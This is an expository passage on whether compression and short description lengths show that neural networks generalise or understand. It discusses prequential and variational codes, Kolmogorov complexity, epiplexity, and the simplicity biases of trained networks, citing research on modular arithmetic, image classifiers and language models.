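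A better encoding of the weights narrows the gap. DeMoss and colleagues trained networks of the same size on modular arithmetic. They rounded the weights and replaced the weight matrices with simpler approximations, as long as the loss changed by less than a set amount, and then ran an ordinary compression program on the result. The output was 30 to 40 times smaller than when they compressed the weights directly. If direct compression leaves the weights near 7.3 million bits, their method would reduce them to roughly 200,000 bits, still more than twice the length of the list.

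The prequential code gives the opposite result. The sender transmits 30% of the entries uncompressed, which takes about 26,000 bits. Both parties train the network on those entries, and the other 70% then take almost no bits to send, so the total is less than a third of the length of the list. DeMoss and colleagues needed only 20% of the table for addition, which would reduce the total to about 17,000 bits if the remaining entries took equally few bits.

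The network's description takes 7.3 million bits, 200,000 or 26,000, depending on the code, and none of these is its true size. *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026) explains that a description length exists only relative to a chosen description language, and storing a fixed number of bits per parameter is only one such language. The Python line is short only for a receiver who has Python. Likewise, the prequential total leaves out the training program. A program of a few kilobytes would add tens of thousands of bits, which matters for a table this small but hardly at all for a large dataset.

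*A Complexity-Based Theory of Compositionality* (Elmoznino, Jiralerspong and colleagues, 2024) describes an object's Kolmogorov complexity as the length of the shortest program that outputs it. No general procedure can compute this length, so every description length that researchers measure is an upper limit on it. A large measurement may mean only that they chose a poor code.

A small description length is more informative because at most 2ᵏ predictors can have descriptions of k bits or fewer. The rule `(a+b)%113` has nine characters, or 72 bits, so there are at most 2⁷² rules of its length. A rule that is wrong on at least 2% of the table has a chance of at most 0.98³⁸³¹, or about 2⁻¹¹², of matching 3,831 entries picked at random. Multiplying the two figures gives a chance of at most about one in a trillion that any nine-character rule with so many errors would match all those entries.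 A nine-character rule that does match them is therefore almost certainly right on more than 98% of the table.

With 200,000 bits the same argument gives no guarantee, because there are far more possible networks than a few thousand examples could rule out. DeMoss and colleagues found that none of their compressed networks was small enough for the argument to give a meaningful guarantee, although those trained with a complexity penalty did generalise. Failing to find a short description of a predictor is therefore only weak evidence that it won't generalise, even though finding one is good evidence that it will.

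### Image classifiers

Blier and Ollivier (2018), in *The Description Length of Deep Learning Models*, measured these codes on two standard image datasets: MNIST, which has 60,000 handwritten digits for training, and CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 small training photographs in ten classes. At the time, deep networks seemed to be at odds with MDL because they had so many parameters. A network has to beat the uniform code, which uses no model and takes log₂ 10 bits per label.

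| Code | MNIST labels | CIFAR-10 labels |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 199 kilobits | 166 kilobits |
| Two-part, 32-bit weights | over 8.6 megabits | over 428 megabits |
| Two-part, compressed weights | over 400 kilobits | over 14 megabits |
| Variational | 22.2 kilobits | 89.0 kilobits |
| Prequential | 4.10 kilobits | 45.3 kilobits |

The variational code is a two-part code in which the sender specifies each weight only as precisely as the labels require. The sender and receiver agree on a probability distribution over weights, and the number of bits needed to send the weights depends on how much the distribution obtained by training differs from it. Geoffrey Hinton and Drew van Camp introduced this approach to neural networks in 1993, and it minimises the description length directly. Yet on CIFAR-10 it took about twice as many bits as the prequential code, and the network that gave the shortest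 variational code classified only about two-thirds of the test photographs correctly. The best network under the prequential code classified 93.3% correctly and needed 0.91 bits per label, compared with 3.32 without a model.

The raw weights take up 428 megabits, but they hold far less information than that about the labels. Once both parties have the photographs, the training procedure and its random choices, the labels determine every weight, so the sender could transmit the labels in 166 kilobits and let the receiver rebuild the network. The raw weights mostly record the random starting point and the training procedure.

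Large networks can memorise random labels and reach 100% accuracy on the training set, so a perfect fit does not prove learning. As a control, Blier and Ollivier gave MNIST's images random labels. The variational code was then as long as the uniform code, about 199,000 bits, and the weights carried no information about the labels. Blier and Ollivier also prove that, for any given code, the chance of saving more than 21 bits on random labels is less than one in a million.

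The prequential code length depends on the training procedure as well as the network. Blier and Ollivier got a shorter code from one architecture when they used data augmentation, which adds altered copies of the pictures to the training data. If the copies are mirror images, for example, the designers have supplied the knowledge that a mirrored cat is still a cat, but the code length doesn't include that information. The prequential code can also make a large network look worse than it is, because the network's early mistakes add to the code length. The best network on CIFAR-10 predicted better than chance after about 1,000 photographs, but its total code was longer than that of random guessing until it had seen 5,000.

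### Language models with and without their weights

Delétang and colleagues compressed a gigabyte each of text, images and speech with Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters. Chinchilla reduced the text, taken from English Wikipedia, to 8.3% of its original size, compared with 32.3% for the widely used program gzip and 23.0% for the stronger LZMA2. Although Chinchilla was trained mainly on text, it also reduced the images to 48.0% and the speech to 21.0%, better than the specialised formats PNG (58.5%) and FLAC (30.3%).

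None of these figures includes the model. At two bytes per parameter, Chinchilla takes up 140 gigabytes, and adding that brings the compressed Wikipedia text to 14,008% of its original size. Leaving the model out makes the compression look too good, because Chinchilla's training data included Wikipedia, and a model that had stored the text word for word would score even better. But counting all 140 gigabytes against a single gigabyte of text is too harsh, since Chinchilla is useful for far more than that. If it kept compressing text to 8.3% of its original size, its total, including the weights, would become smaller than LZMA2's after nearly a terabyte of text.

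A much smaller transformer, with 3.2 million parameters, did compress the Wikipedia text even with its weights counted. Delétang and colleagues trained it on the first tenth of the text, and it reduced the whole to 17.7% of its original size, better than LZMA2. On images, however, it produced files more than twice as large as the originals. The researchers conclude that each amount of data has a best model size, beyond which additional weights add more to the total size than they remove from the compressed data.

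Chinchilla's results on images and speech are harder to attribute to storage. Delétang and colleagues explain them by in-context learning, in which a model picks up regularities from the material it has just read, without changing its weights. The results are evidence that training produced something reusable across very different kinds of data. The compression rates do not show whether this is a general method for finding patterns or a large set of simple rules, such as expecting neighbouring values to be similar.

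### The regret of the prequential code

At the end of a prequential transmission the receiver has both the labels and the trained network. Somebody who had possessed the trained network from the start would have needed fewer bits for the labels alone. The difference is called the regret:

R = L(prequential) − Σᵢ −log₂ p_θ*(yᵢ | xᵢ),

where θ* stands for the final parameters. It is tempting to read the regret as the price of the network itself, and Blier and Ollivier suggested something close to this without proving it.

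Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026) prove in *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* that, for a deterministic training procedure, the expected regret is at least the expected description length of the trained weights. This length is measured with a code that gives short names to the weights the procedure often produces on the given inputs. If a procedure returned the same billion weights whatever the labels were, their description length would be zero. The theorem therefore limits how much the weights depend on the labels, which is different from how simple a function they compute.

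The condition is that the network gives its training labels at least as much probability as an observer could by inferring them from the network's weights and training procedure. Networks that fit their data badly violate it, and so do strong memorisers, whose weights nearly reveal the labels. Nobody can check the condition directly for a realistic network, so Yang and colleagues tested the consequence they cared about, that the regret should track the generalization gap (test error minus training error).

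Across 540 networks trained on CIFAR-10 with different depths and training settings, the correlation between regret and the gap was 0.92, whether the gap was measured in loss or in classification errors. For a rival estimate of the information in the weights, the correlations were only 0.25 for loss and 0.08 for errors. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, the correlation between regret and the gap was also above 0.9 across 99 networks. Three of those networks had negative regret, although a description length cannot be negative. All three fit their data poorly, classifying fewer than a quarter of their training examples correctly.

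Some of this correlation follows from how the regret is defined. The prequential code adds up losses on examples that the network has not yet trained on, and the regret subtracts the final loss on the training set. The regret per example is therefore a kind of generalization gap, averaged over training. This makes it practical, since it requires no separate test set, but it weakens the case that compression explains the generalization. Yang and colleagues also derive a guarantee about test error from the regret. The guarantee includes a term for describing which examples went into the training set, and this term alone is so large that the guarantee cannot rule out a network that fits every training example and misses every test example, so the evidence for the link comes only from the experiments.

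### One rule or many

The prequential results rebut the objection that a network's good fit means nothing because a curve with enough adjustable numbers can pass through any set of points. A network that only passed through its points would need the full number of bits to encode each new label, as networks do when the labels are random. Networks that generalise need far fewer bits, however many parameters they have. Pearl's more careful objection, that fitting data does not reveal causes, is unaffected, because every label in these experiments comes from the same source as the ones before it.

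Labels can also be compressible without following any general rule. In *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, Voita and Titov (2020) trained probes, small auxiliary models, to predict each word's part of speech from the internal activations of the language model ELMo. For comparison, they also trained probes on random tags, giving each word in the vocabulary one tag that it kept wherever it appeared. At ELMo's lowest layer, the probe was more accurate on the random tags (96.3%) than on the real ones (93.7%). The prequential code was correctly shorter for the real tags (173 kilobits) than for the random ones (302 kilobits). But a uniform code for the random tags would have taken over 5 megabits, so the prequential code still compressed them about 17-fold. Because words recur, memorizing an arbitrary table of words and tags shortens the total code if the table is used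 often enough.

A collection of partial rules can save as many bits as one general rule. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, study a measure close to the regret, except that it subtracts the final network's loss on test data instead of training data. They stress that it is "agnostic to the mechanism" behind the improvement. In one of their simplified models, the data fall into separate kinds, each with its own rule. A rule that saves Δ bits on a fraction π of the cases saves πΔ bits per case on average. Ten unrelated rules that each save one bit on a different tenth of the cases therefore save as much in total as a single rule that saves one bit on every case.

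The number of rules does affect how fast a network can learn, and so the length of the prequential code. If the data contain 100 equally common kinds of case, a network needs about 519 examples on average to meet them all, whereas a single rule might be clear after a few. But a network may also learn slowly because its training procedure takes a long time to find a simple rule. The transformer trained on sums modulo 113 received 3,831 entries, or 26,000 bits, to learn a rule that can be written in nine characters. The code length would have been the same if the network had used those bits to learn hundreds of partial rules. Nanda and colleagues found that it had learned one compact algorithm for the whole table by examining its weights and activations.

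## Why a short description need not be an explanation

One cannot tell from code lengths whether a network works by one rule or by hundreds. Some theorists would reply that this hardly matters, because anything that compresses data well enough already understands the data. If they are right, inferring an explanation from compression needs no separate support.

### The case for compression as understanding

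Leibniz pointed out in 1686 that any finite set of points, even points scattered at random, lies on a curve given by some equation. The mathematician Hermann Weyl concluded in 1932 that the notion of a law becomes empty if laws may be arbitrarily complicated. To solve this problem, Chaitin requires a theory to be shorter than the facts it accounts for.

Compression also favours theories that cover more kinds of data. Kepler's laws shorten a table of planetary positions but not records of comets or tides. Newton's laws shorten all three, so they give a shorter total description of the combined data, as Queloz and Beckmann note. On this argument, Kitcher's demand for few patterns with a wide range follows from the demand for short descriptions.

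Ilya Sutskever gives the example of a language model that reads a murder mystery up to the sentence naming the culprit. He argues that predicting the name reliably takes some grasp of the facts, the lies and the motives. With eight equally likely suspects, a model that uses only the cast list needs three bits to encode the name, while a model that can infer the culprit from the story needs almost none.

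Working out who did it would save a model only a tiny fraction of the half a million or so bits that a 100,000-word novel takes at one bit per letter. Following the plot helps with other sentences too, but a model could still compress the book very well without identifying the culprit. The story shows that near-perfect prediction would require understanding the plot, which is a weaker claim than that good prediction proves understanding. In 2006 the computer scientist Marcus Hutter turned the same idea into a contest, with a prize for compressing an extract from Wikipedia. Each entrant's total includes the size of the decompression program, so nobody can win by storing the text inside it.

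In 2018 the philosopher Daniel Wilkenfeld went further in *Understanding as Compression*, proposing that understanding consists in compression. He holds that one person understands a thing better than another if they can generate more useful information about it from a smaller accurate representation. He recalls a fellow graduate student who memorised an entire logic proof for an exam and would have been lost if he had forgotten one step in the middle. An experienced logician remembers the rules of the system and the general strategy, and rebuilds the rest. Wilkenfeld argues that this ability to rebuild a lot from a little is understanding itself, not just a result of it.

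### Compressing the planets and compressing the notation

Wilkenfeld considers the objection that someone could shorten a proof without understanding it any better, by storing a recurring string of symbols once and memorising everything else by brute force. He replies that his account concerns people, who would hardly ever manage to store a proof that way. The reply may work for people, but it doesn't support inferring understanding from compression in networks, which can exploit this kind of repetition.

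Wilkenfeld also considers 22 measurements that follow a quadratic curve plus random error. A tenth-degree curve that fits them closely needs 11 coefficients, whereas the quadratic needs 3 and a list of 22 errors. He accepts that the tenth-degree curve gives more understanding to someone who cares only about these 22 points. The quadratic does better only when the aim is to understand how the points fit into the wider world. Even on his account, then, a short description of the available data is not enough for that wider understanding.

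Queloz and Beckmann conclude that compression follows from understanding but is not identical to it, and call it understanding's "representational shadow". In their example, a stenographer rewrites Brahe's catalogue in shorthand by exploiting regularities in his notation. The same shorthand would work on any other text in that notation, but it would never predict where Venus will be next month. Kepler shortened the same catalogue by exploiting regularities in how the planets move. Queloz and Beckmann call compression "promiscuous" because people can compress the same data using very different structures. Whether a language model exploits patterns among words or patterns in what the words describe is an open question that its compression rate does not settle.

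A shorter theory can be less useful, as a case from logic shows. In 1913 Henry Sheffer showed that a single symbol, A ↑ B, meaning "not both A and B", can replace "and", "or", "not" and "if". But "A or B" then becomes (A ↑ A) ↑ (B ↑ B), and ordinary arguments become almost unreadable. The model is shorter, but the data written in terms of it are longer. This makes everyday reasoning harder, though for someone who studies logic itself it was a discovery. Which compression counts as understanding therefore depends partly on what the person wants to understand.

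In Queloz and Beckmann's account of why human theories are so compact, a good mental model minimises the two-part code, with a weight λ that sets how much the model's own length matters. A physicist looking for a unifying law may set λ high, and an ethnographer interested in what is peculiar to one culture may set it low. Limited memory gives people a reason to keep models short, but Queloz and Beckmann think it would not produce anything as terse as Kepler's laws without the added need to demonstrate and teach what one knows.

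A network trained only to predict faces neither of these social pressures, though its training may favour simple solutions for other reasons. Queloz and Beckmann report no experiments, but if their hypothesis is correct, scientific laws are short partly because people have to teach and learn them, and a network whose method takes longer to describe has not necessarily missed anything about the world.

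### The shortest possible program

Anyone who equates understanding with compression needs a measure of length that does not depend on a clumsy choice of code. The usual candidate is Kolmogorov complexity, K(x), the length of the shortest program that outputs x. A program written in one language can run in another if an interpreter is added to it, so changing languages changes K(x) by at most the length of an interpreter, whatever x is. An interpreter of 100,000 bits is negligible for a file of a billion bits, but it is far longer than a law that fits on one line, so whether such a law has a short description can depend mainly on the choice of language. Kepler's laws, for example, count as short when the language already has words for ellipses and areas.

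No general procedure can compute K, because it would have to try every shorter program, and some of these run forever without giving any sign that they will. Chaitin calls a program elegant if no shorter program in the same language has the same output. He showed the stronger result that proving an N-bit program elegant takes a theory of about N bits.

Suppose a theory of 1,000 bits could prove that certain very long programs are elegant, meaning that no shorter program produces the same output. We could then write a program that searches the theory's proofs until it finds one showing that some program of more than 10,000 bits is elegant, and then runs that program. The search program consists of the theory and a few more instructions, so it can be kept under 10,000 bits. Yet it prints exactly what the longer program prints, so the longer program is not elegant and the theory has proved something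 false.

Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) note in *From Entropy to Epiplexity* that, for typical machines, no one can prove that an object's shortest description is longer than a certain limit, which is often no more than a few thousand bits. The largest AI models hold terabytes. A researcher can show that a network's behaviour has a short description by finding one, but because of this limit cannot prove that a particular large network has none.

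### Separating structure from noise

Kolmogorov complexity has another drawback as a measure of understanding. Almost certainly, no program much shorter than a record of a million coin tosses can output that record, so its complexity is close to the maximum, although there is nothing in it to understand.

Kolmogorov's own remedy was to describe x in two stages, first naming a set S that contains x and then picking x out of the set. His structure function gives, for each number of bits k, the size of the smallest set containing x that a program of k bits can describe:

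h(k) = min{log₂|S| : x ∈ S, K(S) ≤ k}.

As k grows, the description of the set S captures more of the regularities in x, and fewer bits are needed to pick x out of S. Eventually the description captures every regularity, and x looks like a random member of S. The sophistication of x is the length of the shortest description that reaches this point. In symbols, it is the smallest K(S) for which K(x | S) > log₂|S| − c, where c is a small constant.

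Tossing a coin 500,000 times and writing each result twice, as in 00 11 11 00, gives a string of a million bits. Its Kolmogorov complexity is about 500,000 bits, one for each toss. Its sophistication is tiny, because "all strings of doubled bits" takes one line to describe and the string is a typical member of that set. For the tosses written only once, the set is all strings of 500,000 bits. Applied to Brahe's table, the method would put the orbits into the description of the set and leave his measurement errors as noise.

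Highly sophisticated strings exist, but nobody can prove that any particular string is one, for the same reason that nobody can prove that a long program is elegant. The definition also ignores running time, which Chaitin says outright he does not care about. A well-encrypted message, for example, has a fairly short program, consisting of the original text, the key and the encryption method, but the message is indistinguishable from noise to anyone without the key. A trained network also has limited computing power, so a structure that would take longer than the age of the universe to find can't help it predict.

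### What an observer with limited time can extract

Finzi and colleagues build the time limit into the definition. Let X be a source of data, and consider only programs P that can assign probabilities to the data within T steps. Among these, choose the program P* that minimises

|P| + E[log₂ 1/P(X)],

the length of the program plus the expected number of bits needed to encode the data with its help. The length of the winning program, |P*|, is the epiplexity of the data for an observer with time T. The remaining bits are the time-bounded entropy, which is whatever looks random to that observer. Coin tosses have high entropy and almost no epiplexity, and the same is true of the output of a good pseudorandom number generator, even though the generator itself is a short program.

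No one can search all programs, so the researchers estimate epiplexity by training networks. Their simpler method adds up how far the loss on each new piece of data during training exceeds the final loss. This sum is nearly the same as the regret of the prequential code. If the loss falls in a straight line from 5 bits per token to 3 over a million tokens and then stays there, the estimate is a million bits. The researchers call this method a heuristic. A more rigorous method, in which one network learns from data that another generates, usually gives estimates several times smaller, but the two methods rank datasets similarly.

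They tested the idea on rows of 64 cells, each on or off, that change step by step according to a fixed rule. They trained networks to predict the row 48 steps ahead.

- Under rule 15, each cell takes the opposite of its left neighbour's state, so after 48 steps the pattern has simply moved 48 places. The networks learned this quickly, and both epiplexity and entropy were low.
- Under rule 30, the networks made no progress. The entropy was as high as it could be and the epiplexity was close to zero.
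- Under rule 54, a cell flips if at least one of its neighbours is on. The loss kept falling as training went on, and the epiplexity was high.

Each of the three rules fits into eight bits. The amount of structure a network absorbs from data is therefore weak evidence about the length of the rule that produced the data.

Conway's Game of Life shows how a predictor can need more structure than the underlying rule contains. On a grid of cells, a live cell survives if it has two or three live neighbours, and a dead cell comes alive if it has exactly three. This rule produces blocks that never change, patterns that blink, and gliders that move across the grid. Someone with enough time can predict the thousandth step by applying the rule a thousand times, but someone without that time has to learn the kinds of object, their speeds and what happens when they collide. That catalogue is much longer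 than the rule, and on larger grids more kinds of object become worth including.

Finzi and colleagues found this effect with rule 54, though they have not proved it for the Game of Life. Some networks predicted the row 64 steps ahead directly. Others first wrote out the intermediate rows, in 16 stages of four steps each. At low computing budgets, the direct networks gave the shorter total description, and their epiplexity rose as the budget grew. Past a certain budget, the staged networks suddenly did better and the epiplexity dropped sharply, probably because these networks had learned the rule and were running it. The best compressor of the same data was therefore a long collection of shortcuts at one budget and a short law at another. The researchers consider such a drop uncommon and expect that more computing power will usually reveal more structure in natural data.

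Their work also supports part of Sutskever's argument. A mystery writer can pick the murderer first and plant the clues afterwards, but the reader has to reason backwards. In a small version of this, the researchers generated sequences of eight symbols from a table giving the chance that each symbol follows each other one, and showed the network only part of the table. The network learned to look up the chances it could see and to estimate the hidden ones from the sequence so far. The program that generated the sequences did no estimating. Good prediction can therefore require inferences that were not made in producing the data, although the result does not show whether a network makes them by one method or by many.

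### Structure and usefulness on new tasks

Finzi and colleagues suggest that training on data with high epiplexity should prepare a network for new tasks, because the network can reuse the structure it has learned. They trained networks on chess games in two formats. One gave the moves and then the final position, which follows mechanically from the moves. The other gave the final position first, so the network had to infer how the game might have reached it. The position-first format was harder to predict but had higher epiplexity. After further training on 50,000 examples, ten-million-parameter networks from both groups did equally well on chess puzzles, but the position-first network was clearly better at judging which side was ahead, a task with nine possible answers.

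Part of that advantage may come from the format. The judging task, like the position-first games, presents a position and calls for what follows, while the puzzles present a sequence of moves.

The comparison between kinds of data points the same way. In five billion tokens each of web text, chess games and small images, text had the most epiplexity and images the least, with over 99% of the information in the images being random. For larger datasets the researchers use published measurements of how loss falls with more data. If the reducible part of the loss falls as (D₀/D)^β for D training tokens, then with unlimited computing power the epiplexity of the dataset is

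β/(1 − β) · D₀^β · D^(1−β).

With their constants, this comes to about 90 billion bits for a trillion tokens of text and about 5 billion for a trillion tokens of 32 × 32 images. They suggest this difference is one reason training on text helps with so many other tasks.

These figures are hard to reconcile with the idea that transfer comes from compact laws. Ninety billion bits is about 11 gigabytes, and in this theory the most useful data are those whose best model is longest. Like other code lengths, epiplexity does not distinguish one intricate theory from a thousand unrelated partial rules, and Kitcher would count such a set of rules as a failure to unify.

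The researchers stress that high epiplexity does not guarantee better performance on any particular task, since the structure may be irrelevant to it. Su, Potapczynski and colleagues (2026), in *Epiplexity Guided Data Selection and Generation for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, still found that higher epiplexity predicted better results on other tasks, with and without further training, when they rewarded a data generator for raising the epiplexity of a network's training data. *A Controlled Counterexample to Strong Proxy-Based Explanations of OOD Performance* (2026) supports the warning. It objects to too quickly equating the structure that epiplexity defines with the estimate that researchers compute, and that estimate with the structure that a given task needs.

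In *Compositional Objectives*, Vivekananda, Bettadapura and Subramanian (2026) studied a formula that approximates epiplexity, a measure of structure, and rewards a network for spreading information evenly over many directions in its output. They proved that two networks can have the same score even though a simple classifier reading their outputs is always right for one and no better than chance for the other. Suppose pictures show shapes that are red or blue and, independently, round or square, and one network outputs the colour while another outputs the shape. Both outputs vary equally, so the networks score the same, but a classifier can tell circles from squares only by reading the second network's output.

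They also trained networks on 1.28 million ImageNet photographs in 1,000 classes. A fixed second network, the observer, supplied the features from which the formula computed its score. When the observer was given whole photographs, a simple classifier using the trained network's output was right 3.19% of the time. When it was given only masked pieces, accuracy was 7.02%. A different objective cut an observer's error in predicting the output by 83.5%, compared with 18.6% for the masked-piece version, yet accuracy was only 3.30%. The accuracies are very low, each rests on two short training runs, and the formula is only a stand-in for epiplexity. But the mathematical result does not depend on the experiments, and it shows that this kind of score cannot distinguish useful structure from useless structure.

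### Subjects without a short law

In some subjects there may be no short law to find, so a long model would not be a second-best substitute for one. *Direct Fit to Nature* (Hasson, Nastase and Goldstein, 2020) argues that brains and artificial networks both learn by fitting an enormous number of parameters directly to an enormous number of examples. Someone who has seen thousands of faces from many angles can recognise a face from a new angle without a general formula for faces, because the new view lies between views they already know. On this view, such a system does not need the few simple rules that experimenters look for inside it. However, this kind of fitting works only where the examples lie close together.

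The philosopher Nancy Cartwright doubts that even physics is as unified as people think. In *The Dappled World* (1999) she describes the laws of nature as a patchwork, each holding in the special arrangements for which scientists can build a model. One of her examples, taken from Otto Neurath, is a banknote blowing about in a windy square. Kitcher's Newtonian pattern needs a formula for the force on the body, and nobody has one for the banknote. Her critics reply that the forces exist whether or not anyone can write them down, so the same short laws govern the banknote and Mars.

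This dispute matters less for a predictor with limited time. Finzi and colleagues grant that a very short program that simulates basic physics might reproduce natural data. But they add that the computation would probably be out of reach for any physical observer, who must therefore treat such data as full of structure. Even if Cartwright is wrong about the laws, a useful model of the banknote will be long.

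In history, for example, short descriptions exist but predict little. Queloz and Beckmann credit historians with a "schematic" understanding of patterns of political pressure or human motive, which help explain how a war broke out but do not predict when the next one will. A network that predicted historical events better would probably need many more details, and it would be wrong to count those details against it merely because the historian's account is shorter.

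Length is a defect in a model when it comes from storing facts that a rule could supply, but not when it comes from storing real exceptions. English forms the past tense by adding "-ed", and a couple of hundred verbs break this rule. An accurate model has to store "went" as a separate fact about "go", because nothing shorter would produce it. If the model also stores "walked", "talked" and "jumped" as separate facts, it is longer than it needs to be and can't form the past tense of a newly invented verb. It could still score as well on a test of common verbs as a model that uses the rule.

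For English verbs, we know the rule and can check which entries it makes unnecessary. In most subjects where networks do well, we have no such rule to compare them with, and Chaitin's result means that nobody can prove that none exists. In 1600 an astronomer could reasonably have said that the motions of Mars followed no short law, but Kepler published one in 1609.

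## What kind of solution training selects

A network can fit the data without finding a short law, even where one exists. Zhang, Bengio and colleagues showed this in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016), using a small version of the image classifier Inception with about 1.6 million parameters. After training on the 50,000 photographs of CIFAR-10, it correctly labelled all of them and 85.75% of the test photographs. They then gave every training photograph a random label and trained the same network again with the same settings. It still reproduced every training label, but scored 9.78% on the test, about what guessing among ten classes would give.

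The network also fitted pictures of random noise. When the researchers randomised only some of the labels, it fitted all of them and still classified new photographs better than chance, so one network can learn a general pattern and also memorise arbitrary exceptions. Two other architectures trained on the true labels also reached 100% accuracy on the training set, but scored only 76.07% and 52.39% on the test set.

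Zhang and colleagues also proved that a two-layer ReLU network with 2n + d parameters can assign any labels to n inputs of d numbers each. A CIFAR-10 photograph consists of 3,072 numbers, so 103,072 parameters would be enough for the whole training set. Such a network can work like a lookup table. It reduces each input to a position on a line, and its graph bends just before each position, with slopes set so that it passes through every label. Training could in principle have produced something like this for the true labels too. A network's inductive bias is whatever steers it towards one solution that fits the data rather than another.

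### Simple functions fill more of the parameter space

One proposal is that a network with random weights is more likely to compute a given simple function than a given complex one. In *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025) studied functions that take seven binary digits and return one. There are 128 possible inputs, so each function can be written as a list of 128 zeros and ones, and there are 2¹²⁸ such lists (about 3 × 10³⁸). The researchers gave a ten-layer network random weights 100 million times and recorded which function it computed each time. They estimated each function's complexity, K, by how well its list compressed.

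The chance of drawing a particular function of complexity K fell roughly as 2^(−K), while the number of such functions grows as 2^K. The two trends cancel, so random weights are about as likely to give a function at one level of complexity as at another.

A simplified calculation shows why this balance matters. Suppose the true function has a complexity of 30 bits and the network trains on 64 of its 128 values. The true function is one of about 2³⁰ that are equally simple. Among functions of 120 bits, only about one in 2⁶⁴ matches all 64 training values. If the 30-bit and 120-bit levels start with equal total weight, the true function is 2³⁴, or about 17 billion, times more likely than all the 120-bit functions that fit combined. If each function's probability instead falls only as 2^(−K/2), where K is its complexity in bits, the 120-bit level starts with 2⁴⁵ times the weight of the 30-bit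 level, and the 120-bit functions that fit are together about 2,000 times more likely than the true one.

Mingard and colleagues weakened the preference for simple functions in networks that use the smooth function tanh instead of ReLU by drawing the starting weights from a wider range. They estimate that the simplest functions were still about 10²⁵ times more likely than the average function. They trained networks with the stronger and weaker preferences on 64 inputs and tested them on the other 64. The networks with the weaker preference did much worse on simple targets, and both kinds did badly on very complex ones. A learner that picked at random among all the functions that fit the training data did no better than chance. Networks trained on handwritten digits and CIFAR-10 photographs also made more errors when the researchers widened the range of starting weights.

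An earlier study by some of the same researchers found that gradient descent reaches functions with about the same probabilities as drawing weights at random does. Mingard and colleagues offer this to explain why large networks generalise at all. They think much of the recent progress in models such as GPT-4 probably comes from further biases that the training procedure introduces.

### Flat valleys and small weights

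Another argument concerns how precisely training has to set the weights. For example, a network might have two weights, each between −1 and 1, and a solution that requires both to be close to zero, so that the loss nearby is w₁² + w₂². The loss stays below 0.0001 only inside a disc of radius 0.01, which covers about one part in 12,700 of the possible settings. Specifying that disc takes log₂ 12,700, or 13.6 bits. If a solution works with any value of w₂, the loss is just w₁², and it stays below 0.0001 in a strip that covers one part in 100. Specifying the strip takes only 6.6 bits. Researchers call a region like the strip a flat minimum, and training can land in it more easily than in the disc.

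Singular learning theory, a branch of statistics that deals with models of this kind, measures how fast the low-loss region shrinks as the permitted loss falls. Cutting the permitted loss to a hundredth shrinks the disc to a hundredth of its area, but the strip only to a tenth. The areas scale as the permitted loss raised to the powers 1 and ½, and these exponents are the two solutions' local learning coefficients. *Compressibility Measures Complexity* (2025) proves that networks have a two-part code whose extra length depends on this coefficient. In the Pythia family of open language models, estimates of the coefficient closely tracked how far standard techniques, such as rounding the weights, could compress the models.

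Gradient descent also has trouble settling in steep valleys. If the loss is hw²/2, where h is the curvature, and the step size is η, each step multiplies w by 1 − ηh, so if h exceeds 2/η, the weight moves further from the minimum at every step. In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) cite the effect of step size on steepness as one sign that a theory of training is emerging, but add that no unified framework yet explains why networks perform so well.

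Older statistical theory predicted that test error would fall and then rise as a model gained parameters, because a large model starts to fit noise. In many networks, the error rises near the size at which the model can first fit all its training data, but falls again in still larger models, a pattern called double descent. A common explanation is that a model at this threshold can fit the data in very few ways, which may be erratic, whereas a much larger model can fit it in many ways and training selects a smooth one.

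Linear models show how training can favor one solution among many that fit the data. Suppose a model's prediction for a single training example is w₁ + w₂ and the target is 2. Many pairs of weights fit, including (2, 0) and (100, −98). Gradient descent that starts from (0, 0) raises both weights equally and stops at (1, 1), which has the smallest sum of squares of any pair that fits. It therefore avoids large weights like those in (100, −98), but it also misses (2, 0), which is simpler in the sense that it uses only one input.

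Weight decay favours small weights directly, by shrinking every weight by a small fraction at each step. If a sender and a receiver expect the weights to follow a bell curve centred on zero, the number of bits needed to send a weight grows with its square, so a penalty on squared weights is also a penalty on the length of the model's description. On Inception, weight decay raised test accuracy only from 85.75% to 86.03%, and the network could still memorise random labels. In modular addition, however, it appears to be decisive. Freeborn cites a finding by Power and colleagues (2022) that without weight decay the network memorises indefinitely and never learns the general rule.

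### Simple models inside a prompt

In-context learning, in which a language model picks up a task from its prompt, may also favour simple models. *In-Context Learning and Occam's Razor* (Elmoznino, Marty and colleagues, 2025) connects it to the prequential code, which encodes each item in a sequence using a prediction from the items before it. Training a network to make these predictions minimises the length of that code. Across many different tasks, the network with the shortest total code length is one that learns each new task from few examples, and a simple hypothesis usually needs fewer examples than a complicated one.

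As a control, the researchers trained the same kind of transformer to reproduce answers already in the prompt instead of predicting new ones. Given 15 noisy points from a straight line or a cubic curve, the control produced curves with unnecessary higher powers of x, while the next-item predictor stayed closer to the true shape. The advantage of next-item training was clearest with short prompts. With long prompts, both networks predicted new points equally well.

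Training minimises code length in theory, but the code can remain long in practice. On a version of the code-breaking game Mastermind, ordinary gradient descent overtook the transformer once there were many examples. GPT-4 did worse at the same game than a baseline that used only the frequency of each answer in the prompt.

The simple model in this argument is the temporary one that the network forms from the prompt and holds in its activations. The network's weights contain the procedure for forming such models, and the prequential code length does not include that procedure. Elmoznino and colleagues expect training on many tasks to keep the procedure short, because the procedure then cannot be tailored to one dataset. But a network could still form simple models through a large collection of procedures, one for each familiar kind of task.

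### When the simplest rule is the wrong one

In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) defined simplicity precisely as the smallest number of straight pieces in a boundary that separates the classes as well as possible. One piece is enough if all the positive examples lie to the right of zero and all the negative ones to the left, but four are needed if the classes alternate in five slabs along a line.

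The researchers built a dataset in which each example consists of 50 numbers. One threshold on the first number separates the classes, while each of the other 49 needs four thresholds. Any one of the 50 is enough for perfect accuracy, but the trained networks used only the first. Shuffling that number among the examples reduced accuracy to chance, while shuffling the other 49 had no effect. The researchers then made the first number uninformative for a tenth of the examples, which limited any rule based on it to 95% accuracy. The networks still relied on it rather than on any of the other 49, which remained perfectly predictive.

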